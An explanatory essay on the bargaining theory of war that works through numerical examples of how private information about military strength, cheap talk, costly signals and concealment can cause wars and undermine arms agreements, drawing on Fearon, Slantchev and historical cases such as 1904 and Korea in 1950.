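# Private information about capability as a cause of war and of treaty breakdown

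## Why war and failed agreements need explaining

In the study of international relations, the bargaining model of war starts from the fact that fighting is expensive. When two states fight over a province, a port, or influence over a third country, the war eventually ends with some division of what they fought over. Had they agreed on that division at the start, each would hold what it holds now without having paid for the war. Anyone who believes that governments weigh costs against benefits therefore has to explain why they sometimes fight anyway. Arms agreements raise much the same puzzle, since many fail even though they would save both sides money and make them safer.

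Two familiar explanations for war are that leaders are irrational and that they enjoy its gains while soldiers and citizens bear its costs. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, a standard text in the field, accepts that both happen but sets them aside to ask whether war could still break out between two states whose leaders judge soberly and count the whole country's losses as their own. Slantchev (2005), in *Causes of War*, a set of lecture notes for students, explains why to start with this case. If even clear-headed governments can end up at war, goodwill and better judgement will never entirely remove the danger, and real leaders' mistakes only add to it.

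Some earlier explanations of war also assumed rational leaders. A common one was anarchy, the absence of a world government that could punish a state for using force. Fearon replies that anarchy explains why states are free to fight but not why they would want to. Even with no policeman nearby, two people have good reason to avoid a fight if some settlement would leave both of them better off.

### The bargaining range

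A few lines are enough to show that such a settlement exists. Suppose that states A and B dispute something worth 1 in total, and that a settlement gives A a share x and B the remaining 1 − x. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p and B wins everything with probability 1 − p. War costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, both greater than zero and measured on the same scale as the prize.

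On average, A can expect p − cA from a war, so it prefers any peaceful share x larger than that. B can expect 1 − p − cB, so it prefers peace whenever its share, 1 − x, is larger than that, which means x is smaller than p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer peace to war for every x between p − cA and p + cB, an interval called the bargaining range. Its width is the sum of the two sides' costs, cA + cB, less any part that falls below 0 or above 1, so it always contains some settlement as long as fighting has a cost.

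Fearon illustrates this with two players who can keep 100 dollars if they agree on how to divide it. If they don't agree, either can go to war, which costs each of them 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of taking the whole 100. War is therefore worth 30 dollars to each player on average, which is half of 100 less the cost of 20. Neither should accept less than 30 dollars, but any split that gives each of them more than 30 is better for both than war.

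Both players expect to gain 30 dollars from this war. That is not enough to explain why they fight, although many scholars long thought that war happens when each side expects to gain more than it loses. Slantchev's lecture notes show why with a larger example. A and B dispute territory worth 10 billion dollars. A has a 65 per cent chance of winning, and the war would cost A 2 billion and B 1 billion. A can expect to gain 4.5 billion from fighting and B 2.5 billion. Together they would gain 7 billion, which is 3 billion less than the territory is worth because of what the war would cost them. If they make peace, they can share that 3 billion as well. A government should therefore compare war with the best deal on offer, because comparing it with getting nothing makes war look far better than it is.

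The formula also separates capability from resolve, which people often lump together as "strength". Capability is what a state could achieve if it fought or broke an agreement. One example is the fighting quality of Japan's newly reformed army just before its war with Russia in 1904. Resolve is how much a state will sacrifice for what is at stake, such as Britain's readiness in July 1914 to go to war beside France and Russia. Capability affects p and so moves the whole range towards the stronger side. Resolve affects the costs, because cA and cB express the pain of war relative to the value of the prize. A state that hardly cares about a province has a high cost of fighting for it, even if the war would do the state little damage, and will settle for less.

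### What the result takes for granted

The derivation assumes that there is a single true probability that A would win and that both states know this, though they need not agree on what it is. Suppose that each player in the 100-dollar game feels certain of victory. Each then values war at 80 dollars, and no split of 100 gives both of them 80. A bargaining range still exists, because they cannot both be certain to win the same war, but the players don't see it. Rational players would notice the contradiction and doubt their own estimates. Fearon therefore does not accept disagreement about who is stronger as a full explanation, which must also include what keeps the two sides from sharing what they know.

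The states must also not be risk-loving. Roughly, each must like a guaranteed half of the prize at least as much as a coin toss for all or nothing. Most leaders probably meet this condition, because losing the gamble could end their rule. Fearon compares a risk-loving leader to a compulsive gambler and names Hitler as a possible exception. If both sides dislike risk, the argument is stronger, because a range of acceptable deals would exist even if war cost nothing.

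Finally, the disputed stake must be divisible, so that some available settlement falls inside the range. A stake that cannot be shared, such as a throne, could in principle cause a war between rational states. Fearon finds this explanation weak because governments can usually pay compensation, link the dispute to another one or take turns.

### The two explanations that survive

If a deal that suits both sides nearly always exists, explaining war means showing what stops them from finding it or relying on it. Fearon argues that only two kinds of obstacle explain this convincingly.

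One is private information, meaning something relevant that only one side knows, together with a reason to lie about it. Slantchev's example changes one detail of the territorial dispute, making B's cost of fighting either 1 billion dollars or 4 billion. B knows which, but A can only guess, putting a 30 per cent chance on the low cost and 70 per cent on the high one. Theorists call these two versions of B its types, a strong B and a weak B. A strong B still expects 2.5 billion from a war and will refuse anything less. A weak B would lose half a billion by fighting, so it would rather give up the whole territory than go to war. A weak B would therefore like A to believe that it is strong.

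This gain from exaggerating or concealing private information is the incentive to misrepresent, and the explanation depends on it. If B had no reason to lie, it could tell A its costs and the two could settle. Because B does have a reason, A cannot take its word, and a strong B that tells the truth has no easy way to be believed. A must then make its demand at some risk of asking for more than a strong opponent will accept.

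Private information is easy to confuse with shared uncertainty, in which neither side knows something relevant but both know the odds. In the 100-dollar game, for example, nobody can say who would win a war, but both players know that the chances are even. That uncertainty is about as great as it could be, yet it doesn't prevent a deal, because the calculation of the bargaining range already includes it in p. Two governments can be very unsure how a war between them would go and still easily see that they should avoid it.

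The other obstacle that Fearon accepts is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. He gives the example of two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face an open gunfight. With no sheriff to enforce a peace, neither can trust the other's promise, and the victim of the first betrayal gets no chance to punish it. This happens even though the two men have no secrets and understand each other perfectly. Fearon uses the same problem to explain why a state may start a war now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

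Anarchy has a more specific role here than before. It matters when one side has a reason to break a bargain and nobody can enforce it.

### Arms agreements are bargains too

Preparing for war is also expensive. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put the world's military spending in 2016 at about 2.2 per cent of its gross product. They argue that arming is puzzling for the same reason that war is. A state arms because weapons improve its prospects in a war, and better prospects get it better terms in peacetime disputes. In the agreement that they model, its rival offers those terms, or something close to them, in return for a promise not to build the weapons, and both states gain by avoiding military spending and conflict. They add that arming is, if anything, more puzzling than war, since wars are rare and states arm almost everywhere.

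Unlike a division of 100 dollars, an arms agreement has to last. Fearon (1998) observes in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that almost every attempt at cooperation between states goes through the same stages. The states must first choose among many possible treaties, over which their interests conflict. They must then monitor and enforce the one they chose, and if circumstances change, one of them may demand new terms. An agreement can fail at any of these stages.

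States may never sign an arms agreement at all. By 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had been negotiating for six years over a ban on all nuclear tests, and the main sticking points were how many inspections the Soviets would allow on their soil and how the inspectors would work. The two governments settled for a narrower treaty that needed no inspectors, because each could easily detect from outside whether the other had resumed tests in the atmosphere. Trouble with inspections was not always the real reason for refusing an agreement. In a memo of June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up the resulting bargaining power for little in return. Fearon reads the memo as a decision to hold out. Dulles knew that the arms race was costly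 and expected the Soviets to give in first.

Or the states sign, and one of them secretly breaks the agreement. It benefits from its rival's restraint while building what it promised not to build, hoping to finish before anyone finds out. This is the gunslingers' problem again, except that the outcome also depends heavily on how well the victim can detect cheating. A rival that expects to catch cheating early can threaten to withdraw its side of the bargain, and the threat may be enough to deter the other from cheating. The prospect of hidden cheating can also prevent a treaty by persuading a cautious government not to sign.

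A party to an agreement may also abandon it openly. An agreement that first suited both parties may stop suiting one of them, and that party can threaten to return to unrestrained competition unless it gets better terms, even if nobody has cheated. Or a government may withdraw because it suspects cheating that it cannot prove. An outsider may then find it hard to tell whether hidden information ended the treaty or was only an excuse for leaving.

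### Why time matters

Detecting cheating on an agreement is useful only if there is still time to respond. Three measures of time describe this problem. They are easiest to see in *Agreements Have a Clock*, where the economist Gan (2026) uses them to model a pause in the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, between a leading country and a follower.

Breakout time is how long a state needs, once it starts to break an agreement, to reach the capability the agreement was meant to withhold. In Gan's scenario, which is illustrative and does not measure any real country, the follower is six months behind when both sides stop. If it secretly resumes work at once, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's level, a period Gan calls the catch-up time.

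Detection time is the time between the start of a breach and its discovery. If the follower resumes work in January and inspectors notice in November, the detection time is ten months.

The response window is the time within which someone must discover a breach for a response to work. It equals breakout time minus the time the response takes. Suppose the leader would need three months to restart its own halted programme. If breakout time is 12 months, the response window is nine months, so discovering the breach in month ten would be too late, even though the follower has not yet caught up.

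The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has long reasoned in a similar way. It asks how long a state would need to turn diverted material into bomb parts, assuming that the state already has the hidden facilities it needs and has tested the process. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, detection time should roughly equal this conversion time. Taken literally, this standard is too lenient, because inspectors who used all of that time would leave other governments none in which to respond. Subtracting the time governments need to respond from the allowed detection time corrects this, and the correction matters most when a state could build a weapon quickly.

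Two governments considering a pause in frontier AI would each have to guess the other's breakout time, and perhaps their own. That uncertainty might be enough by itself to make cooperation fail, or cooperation might fail only when one side knows something about its own speed that the other cannot find out.

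## How hidden strength makes a deal fail

The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey made the best-known claim that wars grow out of misjudged strength. In *The Causes of War* (1973) he wrote, in a line that Fearon quotes, that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". According to his publisher's summary (Simon & Schuster), Blainey studied more than 200 years of conflict and found that leaders who chose war usually held incompatible beliefs. Either each side expected to win, or one expected to win and the other expected at least to avoid defeat. Peace, in his account, comes when rivals roughly agree on who is stronger. A 1973 Kirkus review reports that he therefore rejected the old doctrine that an even balance of power keeps the peace, and thought one side's clear superiority more likely to prevent war. This fits his theory, since rivals can hardly disagree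 about who is stronger when one is far ahead.

Two players can disagree about who would win a war and still reach a deal, unless the disagreement is too large. In the 100-dollar game, war costs each player 20 dollars. Let p and r be A's and B's estimates of their own chances of winning. A will accept no less than 100p − 20 dollars, and B no less than 100r − 20. When the estimates agree, p and r add up to 1, which leaves 40 dollars to bargain over. If each player thinks it has a 65 per cent chance of winning, each wants at least 45 dollars and only 10 remain. If each thinks it has a 75 per cent chance, each wants at least 55, and no division of 100 dollars satisfies both.

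The bargaining range disappears once p + r exceeds 1.4, which is 1 plus the two players' combined war costs as a share of the prize. States can therefore disagree about their relative strength and still reach a deal if the disagreement is smaller than the combined cost of fighting.

Fearon finds a large disagreement of this kind before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders believed that they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50 per cent chance if it attacked at once. If "almost certainly" means 90 per cent, the two estimates add up to 140 per cent. No deal would then have looked acceptable to both governments unless their combined losses from war were going to equal at least 40 per cent of the value of what was in dispute. Fearon traces much of the gap to Japan's private information. Its spies had given it a clear picture of Russian weaknesses,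 and it knew better than any European power except Britain how much its own army had improved.

Rival governments can also reach conflicting estimates for reasons other than private information. Blainey blamed moods that lead nations to evade reality. Military analysts may also draw different conclusions from the same facts because war is complicated. Fearon accepts that both happen but considers neither a fully rational explanation. He follows the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that two rational people with the same information should arrive at the same estimate. On this view, private information is the only rational source of disagreement, although theorists dispute whether two rational states could both stay optimistic once each had noticed the other's confidence.

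### Making a demand without knowing the opponent

War can start without both states being optimistic about winning, and even without a disagreement about strength, because a state can misjudge how much its rival is willing to suffer. Fearon makes this point against Blainey with a simple take-it-or-leave-it bargaining model. State A seizes a share x of whatever is in dispute, and state B then either accepts this or goes to war to reverse it.

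If A knows everything about B, there is no war. A takes p + cB, the most that B will tolerate, where p is A's chance of winning and cB is B's cost of fighting. If A lacks some of this information, it must choose between a modest demand that B will surely accept and a larger one that might start a war. Slantchev calls this the risk-return trade-off.

Fearon works out A's best choice for the case where both sides know p but only B knows its own cost of fighting. B fights if that cost is less than x − p. Let H be the probability of this, which grows as A demands more. A then expects, on average,

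H × (p − cA) + (1 − H) × x.

A's expected payoff is what it gets from war times the chance of war, plus what it gets from peace times the chance of peace. When A raises its demand slightly, it gains a little in every case where B still accepts, but loses the whole difference between a deal and a war in the few cases where the increase drives B to fight. A should keep raising its demand until these gains and losses balance.

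If B's cost of war might be as low as zero, the only demand that carries no risk of war is x = p. Fearon proves that when A's own cost of war is small enough, its best demand is always larger than p, so some risk of war remains even if A judges its chances and the situation correctly. Slantchev stresses that this is a calculated risk and not a mistake, since A knows the odds and accepts them. Blainey also denied that wars are accidents, according to *The Paradoxes of War*, The Sydney Institute's review of his book, although he thought that leaders often fail to foresee how long and bloody a war will be.

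### An example with a strong and a weak opponent

Fearon's proof covers a hidden cost of fighting. Hidden strength works in much the same way, as an example with invented numbers can show. A and B dispute something worth 100, and war would cost each of them 20. A would have a 70 per cent chance of beating a weak B and a 30 per cent chance of beating a strong B. Only B knows whether it is weak or strong.

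A weak B wins a war 30 per cent of the time, so it expects 30 − 20 = 10 from fighting and will let A take up to 90. A strong B wins 70 per cent of the time, expects 50 from fighting, and will let A take no more than 50. (If a deal and a war are worth the same to B, assume that it takes the deal.)

A has only two demands worth considering. If it demands 50, both types of B accept. If it demands 90, a weak B accepts and a strong B fights. A strong B also fights if the demand is anywhere between 50 and 90, and A gets less from a weak B than it would by demanding 90. Any demand above 90 leads to war with both types.

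Let q be the chance that B is weak. The safe demand gives A 50 for certain. The large demand gives A 90 if B is weak but leads to war if B is strong, and that war is worth only 30 − 20 = 10 to A. On average the large demand gives A 90q + 10(1 − q), or 10 + 80q, which is more than 50 whenever q exceeds one half. If q is 0.6, A expects 58 from the large demand, so it demands 90 and accepts a 40 per cent chance of war.

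A deal was possible whether B was weak or strong. If B was weak, any share for A between 50 and 90 would have suited both states, and if B was strong, any share between 10 and 50 would have. But A did not know which type it faced, and it did better on average by guessing. A strong B would not have helped itself by announcing its strength, because a weak B would have made the same claim.

A is more willing to gamble on a large demand when war would do less damage. If each side's losses from war were 10, A would make its large demand (in this case 80, compared with a safe demand of 40) once the chance that B is weak exceeded one third. If each side's losses were 30, that chance would have to exceed 60 per cent.

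The danger may also depend on how evenly matched the rivals are. In *Information, Power, and War*, Reed (2003) used a model of this kind and historical data to conclude that gaps in information are greatest when two states are close to equal in power, and that this makes conflict more likely. His conclusion is consistent with Blainey's doubts about the balance of power, though Reed does not assume that leaders are carried away by their moods.

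### When neither side knows

Suppose instead that B does not know whether it is strong or weak either, but both states know that it has a 60 per cent chance of being weak. Both then put A's chance of winning at 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 54 per cent. B expects to win 46 per cent of the time, so war is worth 46 − 20 = 26 to it. A demands 74 and B accepts the remaining 26, so there is no war.

A is as uncertain about B's true strength as it was before, but B is now uncertain too, so B no longer has an advantage in knowledge. By comparison, if both states knew B's strength, A would demand 90 from a weak B and 50 from a strong one.

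| Who knows B's type | A's demand | Chance of war | A's average result | B's average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both states | 90 if B is weak, 50 if B is strong | None | 74 | 26 |
| Neither state | 74 | None | 74 | 26 |
| Only B | 90 | 40 per cent | 58 | 26 |

A's average payoff is the same whether everybody or nobody knows B's type. When only B knows, it falls by 16, which is the combined losses from a war, 40, multiplied by the 40 per cent chance of one. The war here therefore results from the asymmetry rather than from uncertainty alone. Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish the two. *Information, Uncertainty, and War* (2017), a survey of research on the bargaining model, treats "uncertainty" as another name for asymmetric, or private, information.

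Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026), in *Learning When to Fight*, prove a more general version of the result. In their model, B does not know its own strength at first but can pay to discover it in secret, for instance by holding a military exercise or testing a weapon. If this is too expensive, B never does it, so both states remain equally uncertain and war never happens.

Gibilisco and colleagues also explain why shared ignorance may not last. In the example, B accepts 26 because that is what it expects from a war on average. If B secretly learned that it was strong, it would fight instead and expect 50, a gain of 24. Since B has a 40 per cent chance of being strong, a secret test would be worth up to 9.6 to it. They find that B is most tempted to test its strength when A makes exactly the demand it would make of an ignorant B. That demand leaves B barely willing to accept, so a little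 more knowledge is most likely to change its mind.

Private knowledge doesn't always make war more likely, however. Suppose A wrongly believes that B knows its own type, and demands 90. B, which doesn't know its type, expects 26 from war, so it refuses the 10 on offer and fights. If B had known its type, it would have fought only if it was strong, and the chance of war would have been 40 per cent. In the model of Gibilisco and colleagues, war is most likely when secret learning takes moderate effort, partly because A then cannot tell whether B has made that effort.

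Giving A more information doesn't reliably prevent war either. *Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) studies a version in which A's chance of winning is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and only B knows the true one. If each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting, A's best choice is to demand 90 per cent of the prize, which leads to war 80 per cent of the time. Now let A receive one piece of bad news, such as a lost skirmish. A becomes less uncertain and cuts its demand to 70 per cent, yet the chance of war rises to 84 per cent. This is because A now has good reason to think that B is strong, but doesn't lower its demand enough to match.

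Good news has the opposite effect at these costs. After winning a skirmish, A demands about 92 per cent of the prize, and the chance of war falls to about 67 per cent. Good and bad news are equally likely beforehand, so on average the skirmish lowers the risk slightly, to about 76 per cent. Fey's result is therefore that particular pieces of news can make war more likely. Learning does not make war more likely overall, at least with these numbers.

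### Hidden strength and hidden resolve

Slantchev's territorial dispute closely resembles the example of the strong and the weak B, except that B hides its cost of fighting. A can demand 7.5 of the 10 billion dollars at stake without risking war. Demanding everything carries a 30 per cent risk of war, but A does so because it gets 8.35 billion on average.

In that dispute, a war is worth 4.5 billion to A whichever type of B it meets, because A has a 65 per cent chance of winning against both. When B hides its strength, the value of war to A depends on which type B is. In the example where the stake is 100, a war is worth 50 to A against a weak B and only 10 against a strong one. Worse for A, the strong B is the type that refuses large demands. A has a 54 per cent chance of winning a war against an unknown B, but only a 30 per cent chance once B has refused to give up 90.

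Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), study how much this difference matters. They ask what any negotiating procedure could achieve, including several rounds of offers or an arbitrator's help, as long as either state can always refuse a settlement and fight.

If states hide only their resolve, some procedure can always keep the peace. An arbitrator could propose dividing the prize according to each side's chance of winning, which in Slantchev's dispute means 6.5 billion for A and 3.5 billion for B. A and both types of B would accept, because war would bring each of them less. No one has to learn B's resolve. War remains possible if A can choose what to demand, as it does in Slantchev's version, but the negotiating procedure is then partly to blame.

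If states hide their strength, there may be no such division. In the example where the stake is 100, suppose that war costs each side 10 instead of 20. A strong B now expects 60 from a war. A weak B can always act like a strong one, so any procedure that never ends in war must give both types the same average amount, at least 60. A expects 54 − 10 = 44 from fighting a B whose type it does not know. Together they need at least 104, but only 100 is available, so no procedure can guarantee peace.

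With the original war costs of 20, a strong B needs at least 50 and A needs at least 34, so an arbitrator who gave A any share between 34 and 50 could keep the peace with either type of B. In this example, peace can be guaranteed only if the two sides' costs add up to at least 24, the gap between A's 54 per cent chance of beating an unknown B and its 30 per cent chance of beating a strong one. Fey and Ramsay note that when costs are lower, a rich outsider could make up the shortfall. If war costs each side 10, a subsidy of 4 would be enough.

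Fey and Ramsay's example of hidden resolve is the 1930s, when British officials had a fairly good idea of Germany's armaments but did not know how far Hitler would go for his territorial goals. Their example of hidden strength is the 1973 war between Israel and its neighbours. After the 1967 war, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would defend itself, but they did not know how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts. The example fits only to the extent that Israel knew this better than they did. If Israel could not have predicted its army's performance either, that part of the uncertainty was shared and could not have prevented a deal in the way that private information can.

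Fearon doubted that hidden strength matters as often as hidden resolve. If it did, a government should become less confident of winning when a rival refuses to back down, just as A should after B refuses to give up 90. In 1995 he wrote that he knew of no clear instance of leaders reasoning this way during a crisis, although they very often revise their opinion of a rival's willingness to fight. He thought that disagreements about strength might come more from the difficulty of predicting wars than from military secrets. Diplomatic records may omit such doubts, since few officials want to write down that they now expect to lose, but the lack of recorded examples is still some evidence against the view that hidden capability causes many wars.

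## Why states do not simply reveal their strength

A state that is unsure of its rival's strength could ask about it, and Fearon builds his argument about private information on this point. Governments that disagree about who would win a war could compare what they know, agree on an estimate and settle on terms that both prefer to fighting. German leaders in July 1914 could have asked the British and the Russians what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia, and an honest answer that the Germans believed might have prevented the First World War. A lack of information can therefore explain a war only if something stops the better-informed side from sharing what it knows.

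Research on lawsuits developed in the same way. Early work attributed costly trials to the parties' different expectations of the verdict, and later work traced those expectations to what each party privately knew about its own case.

### Claims that cost nothing

Suppose B can say anything about its strength before A makes its demand. Economists call such statements cheap talk, because the speaker gives up nothing by making them, whether they are true or false. In the earlier example, where A demands 90 out of 100 without knowing B's strength, a weak B would keep 50 instead of 10 if A believed B was strong. A weak B therefore makes the same claim as a strong B, so A learns nothing and still demands 90.

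A weak B gains nothing from this lie because A ignores it. But if A began to trust such claims, lying would become profitable. An agreement to be honest would therefore not hold, even though an honest answer would be worth 16 to A on average.

Fearon proves a more general result for a dispute over a single issue in which only B knows its cost of fighting. Even if B can choose among many announcements, A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing. Suppose instead that A demanded less after one announcement than after another. Any B that would have accepted the larger demand would switch to the announcement that brings the smaller one. Only a B that intended to refuse would still make the other announcement, so A's larger demand would be certain to cause a war, and A would do better to ask for less. The proof assumes that A does not pick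 its demand at random. Fearon suspected that the result holds without this assumption but could not prove it.

On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but it had little effect because the Germans knew that Russia would want to sound determined whether or not it was. Three days earlier the German secretary of state, Jagow, had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

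Cheap talk, meaning costless statements, can sometimes be informative. States that expect to deal with each other repeatedly in similar disputes may tell the truth to protect their reputation. *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2010) also finds that, in a model with two disputed issues, costless statements about resolve can greatly change what a rival believes and does. One way to understand this is that a state that has to say which issue matters more to it cannot put both first. This result concerns resolve, however, and a state that wants to seem militarily strong has no similar reason to understate the strength of part of its army.

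### Signals that carry a cost

To distinguish itself from a weak state, a strong state must do something the weak one would be unwilling to copy. Fearon lists five common methods: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, stationing or supporting troops abroad, and making public threats that would damage a leader at home if they proved empty. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), he sorts such signals into two kinds. A leader can sink costs, by spending money or effort that is lost whatever happens next, or tie hands, by making it more damaging to back down later. Mobilising an army does some of both.

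Experiments give this reasoning some support. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek tested these two kinds of signal and two others, and found that each could make a claim more credible when its cost was high. However, governments in a crisis have far more at stake than participants in an experiment.

An example with invented numbers, based on a model in *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010), shows how a signal can be both believable and dangerous. This time B makes the demand, and A either accepts it or fights. The stake is again 100, and A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B is strong. War costs each side 10. If A decides to fight, it can spend another 10 on calling up reserves, which lowers B's chance of winning.

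| | A fights without reserves | A calls up reserves |
|---|---|---|
| Weak B's chance of winning | 40 per cent | 35 per cent |
| Strong B's chance of winning | 80 per cent | 65 per cent |

The reserves are worth calling up only against a strong B. If A knew that B was weak, it would expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a war and would let B take up to 50. If A knew that B was strong, it would call up its reserves, expect 35 − 20 = 15, and let B take up to 85.

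Suppose that B reveals its type through its demand, asking for 50 if it is weak and 85 if it is strong. A weak B would also like to ask for 85, and only the danger of war can discourage it. If A refuses, a weak B faces an opponent with reserves and expects just 35 − 10 = 25, so it gains nothing by asking for 85 if A refuses that demand at least 58 per cent of the time. A is willing to refuse this often because accepting and fighting are both worth 15 to it. A strong B expects 55 from war, so it still finds the large demand worth the risk.

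A now learns B's type, but the chance of war is at least 35 per cent (58 per cent of the 60 per cent of cases in which B is strong). If B had asked for 73 whether it was weak or strong, there would have been no war, because A expects only 27 from fighting a B whose type it does not know and would have accepted. Fearon makes the general point that costly signals do not always remove the risk of war and may increase it. A signal is often convincing because it might cause a war that a weaker state would be too afraid to risk.

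A strong state may get better terms without running a higher risk of war if it signals its strength in a way that also makes it stronger. Slantchev argued in earlier work that building up forces discourages bluffing because it is expensive, and gives the rival more reason to give way because it worsens the rival's prospects in a war.

Fighting can itself signal strength. Fearon suggests that a small nation such as Finland or Chechnya may fight a war it expects to lose in order to show larger neighbours that it is hard to subdue. A rising state may also seek a war to prove that it is stronger than others realise, and a state that seems to be declining may fight to show that it is still strong.

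### Reasons to hide strength

A state may want to seem strong, because a reputation for strength wins concessions and deters attacks, but it can also have good reasons to hide its strength. A rival that knows its plans or where its forces are can prepare against them, and a surprise attack depends on secrecy. States can also conceal information for political reasons. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, concealed how firmly Germany supported Austria, because he feared that Germany would otherwise look like the aggressor and lose sympathy in Britain and among its own Social Democrats. For the same reason he avoided asking the British directly what they would do.

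Fearon also uses the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 to show why two governments with very different estimates of the odds may be unable to correct them by talking. Russia and Japan exchanged proposals about Korea and Manchuria during 1903, and Japan repeatedly offered a compromise, but the Tsar and his advisers made no real concessions. They did not want a war in Asia, which they thought would draw resources and attention away from more important regions, but they were sure of their own strength and did not think Japan would dare to attack. On 4 February 1904 a Japanese imperial council, which had heard from the chief of staff that the odds were even, decided on war.

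If Japan could have convinced Russia that its chances were this good, it might have done so, since almost all historians who have studied the case closely agree that it did not want war for its own sake. But Russia had no reason to trust Japanese claims about the quality of Japan's army, because a weak Japan would have made the same claims. Explaining its war plan would have been more persuasive, but it would also have helped Russia prepare. According to the Center for Maritime Strategy's *Japan's Strategic Decision to Attack the Russian Fleet in Manchuria, 1904*, the Japanese assumed that Russia's Baltic fleet could not reinforce the squadron at Port Arthur before October. If Japan had revealed how much depended on this delay, Russia could have sent the ships sooner. The surprise attack on Port Arthur in February did not destroy the squadron there, and the Japanese fleet suffered serious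 casualties, but the attack secured the sea routes that Japan needed for its later victories on land.

Secrecy was probably not the only reason for Russia's confidence. Many Russians held the Japanese army in contempt, and better information might not have changed their minds. But most European observers also expected Russia to win. The main exception was Britain, which had recently become Japan's ally and knew its forces better, and this suggests that missing information mattered. Fearon thought it plausible that concealment helps to explain disagreements about strength, but noted that nobody had yet worked out the theory.

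Slantchev's model supplies part of that theory. He wanted to explain why China hid its army when it entered the Korean War in 1950. In late September the United States was deciding whether to send its forces, which were fighting under the United Nations, across the 38th parallel into North Korea. China wanted to prevent this, but its warnings were ambiguous, and the Americans saw none of the preparations they would have expected before a major war. China then secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea. The troops hid by day. Units that had to march in daylight were ordered to stand still when an aircraft appeared, and officers could shoot anyone who moved. In late November the American command, believing it faced no more than about 70,000 Chinese soldiers, began an offensive that was supposed to bring its own soldiers home by Christmas. A Chinese counterattack defeated it.

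In 1950, an open show of force by China might have stopped the Americans at the 38th parallel or soon after they crossed it. But it would also have exposed Chinese troops to American bombing and given the United States time to send more forces. China's secrecy misled the Americans about its resolve as well as its capability, because they took the lack of visible preparation as evidence that China would not fight.

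The strong B in the last example faces the same dilemma. During bargaining, B gains from seeming strong, because A will then give up 85 instead of 50. But if bargaining fails, B gains from having seemed weak, because A then fights without its reserves, and war is worth 70 to B instead of 55. Slantchev finds that a strong state may respond by sometimes making the same modest demand as a weak one.

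With the numbers above, a weak B could always ask for 70, while a strong B asks for 70 two-thirds of the time and for 85 otherwise. A accepts a demand for 70, since B is then equally likely to be weak or strong, but refuses a demand for 85 half the time, knowing that B is strong. A strong B gets 70 on average from either demand, so it is willing to make both. War happens only 10 per cent of the time, compared with at least 35 per cent when B always reveals its type. Hiding strength can therefore make war less likely, although several other patterns of behaviour are also possible, including the one in which B always asks for 73.

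Concealment is more dangerous if a strong B would rather fight even a well-prepared A than accept the modest share. B then makes the modest demand only if A might refuse it, hoping to lure A into fighting without its reserves. This fits the Chinese attack in Korea fairly well, but Slantchev does not offer his model as a full account of that war. He leaves out the domestic politics of both countries, and accepts that by November perhaps only open Soviet support for China could have deterred the Americans.

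In Slantchev's model, a state hides its strength less often when a surprise would do more damage. A rival with more to lose from being caught unprepared calls up its reserves on weaker suspicion, which makes the deception harder to carry out.

Deception also makes it harder for the deceiver to learn how strong its rival is. A rival's willingness to take risks is usually some evidence of strength. But a state that has tricked its rival into overconfidence cannot draw this conclusion, because the trick may be the only reason the rival is taking risks. Both sides can then stay optimistic until the fighting starts.

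Slantchev uses the same model to question the common argument that democracies have an advantage in crises because their public politics make it hard for leaders to bluff, so rivals should take their threats more seriously. A government that cannot bluff may also be unable to feign weakness. In the example, a weak B that cannot hide its type gets 50 instead of 70, and a strong one runs a higher risk of war when it asks for 85. This argument is mainly about resolve, since Slantchev thinks rivals can usually see a state's armed forces more easily than its willingness to use them.

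### When a state can prove its strength

A state can sometimes prove its strength instead of relying on claims or risky signals. It could, for instance, invite foreign officers to count its missiles or watch a test. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that secrecy tends to break down when proof is free. They were writing about sellers who know the quality of their goods and buyers who do not, but the argument also works for states. It requires that B loses nothing by proving its strength, that B can withhold the proof but not forge it, and that A knows the proof exists.

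Suppose A thinks B's chance of winning a war is equally likely to be 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 per cent, and offers better terms the stronger it thinks B is. If B always stayed silent, A would assume the average, 50 per cent, so B would do better to prove its strength if its chance were 60 or 70 per cent. A would then infer from silence that B's chance was 30, 40 or 50 per cent. These average 40, so B should also offer proof if its chance is 50 per cent. The remaining two average 35, so B should offer proof at 40 per cent too. B has no reason to offer proof at 30 per cent, so A can treat silence as a sign that this is B's chance. Economists call this process unravelling. If military strength worked like this, A would always know how strong B was, and hidden capability could not cause a war.

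States struggle to reveal their strength partly because much of it is hard to prove. Foreign officers can count tanks, but until there is a war they cannot easily tell how well an army will fight under pressure or how good its generals are. Japan could have shown Russia its regiments in 1903 without changing Russia's opinion of them.

Proof of strength can also help the rival. If China had shown the Americans its troops in Korea, it would have shown them where to bomb. A state faces a similar problem when it must open military sites to inspectors to prove that it is keeping an arms agreement.

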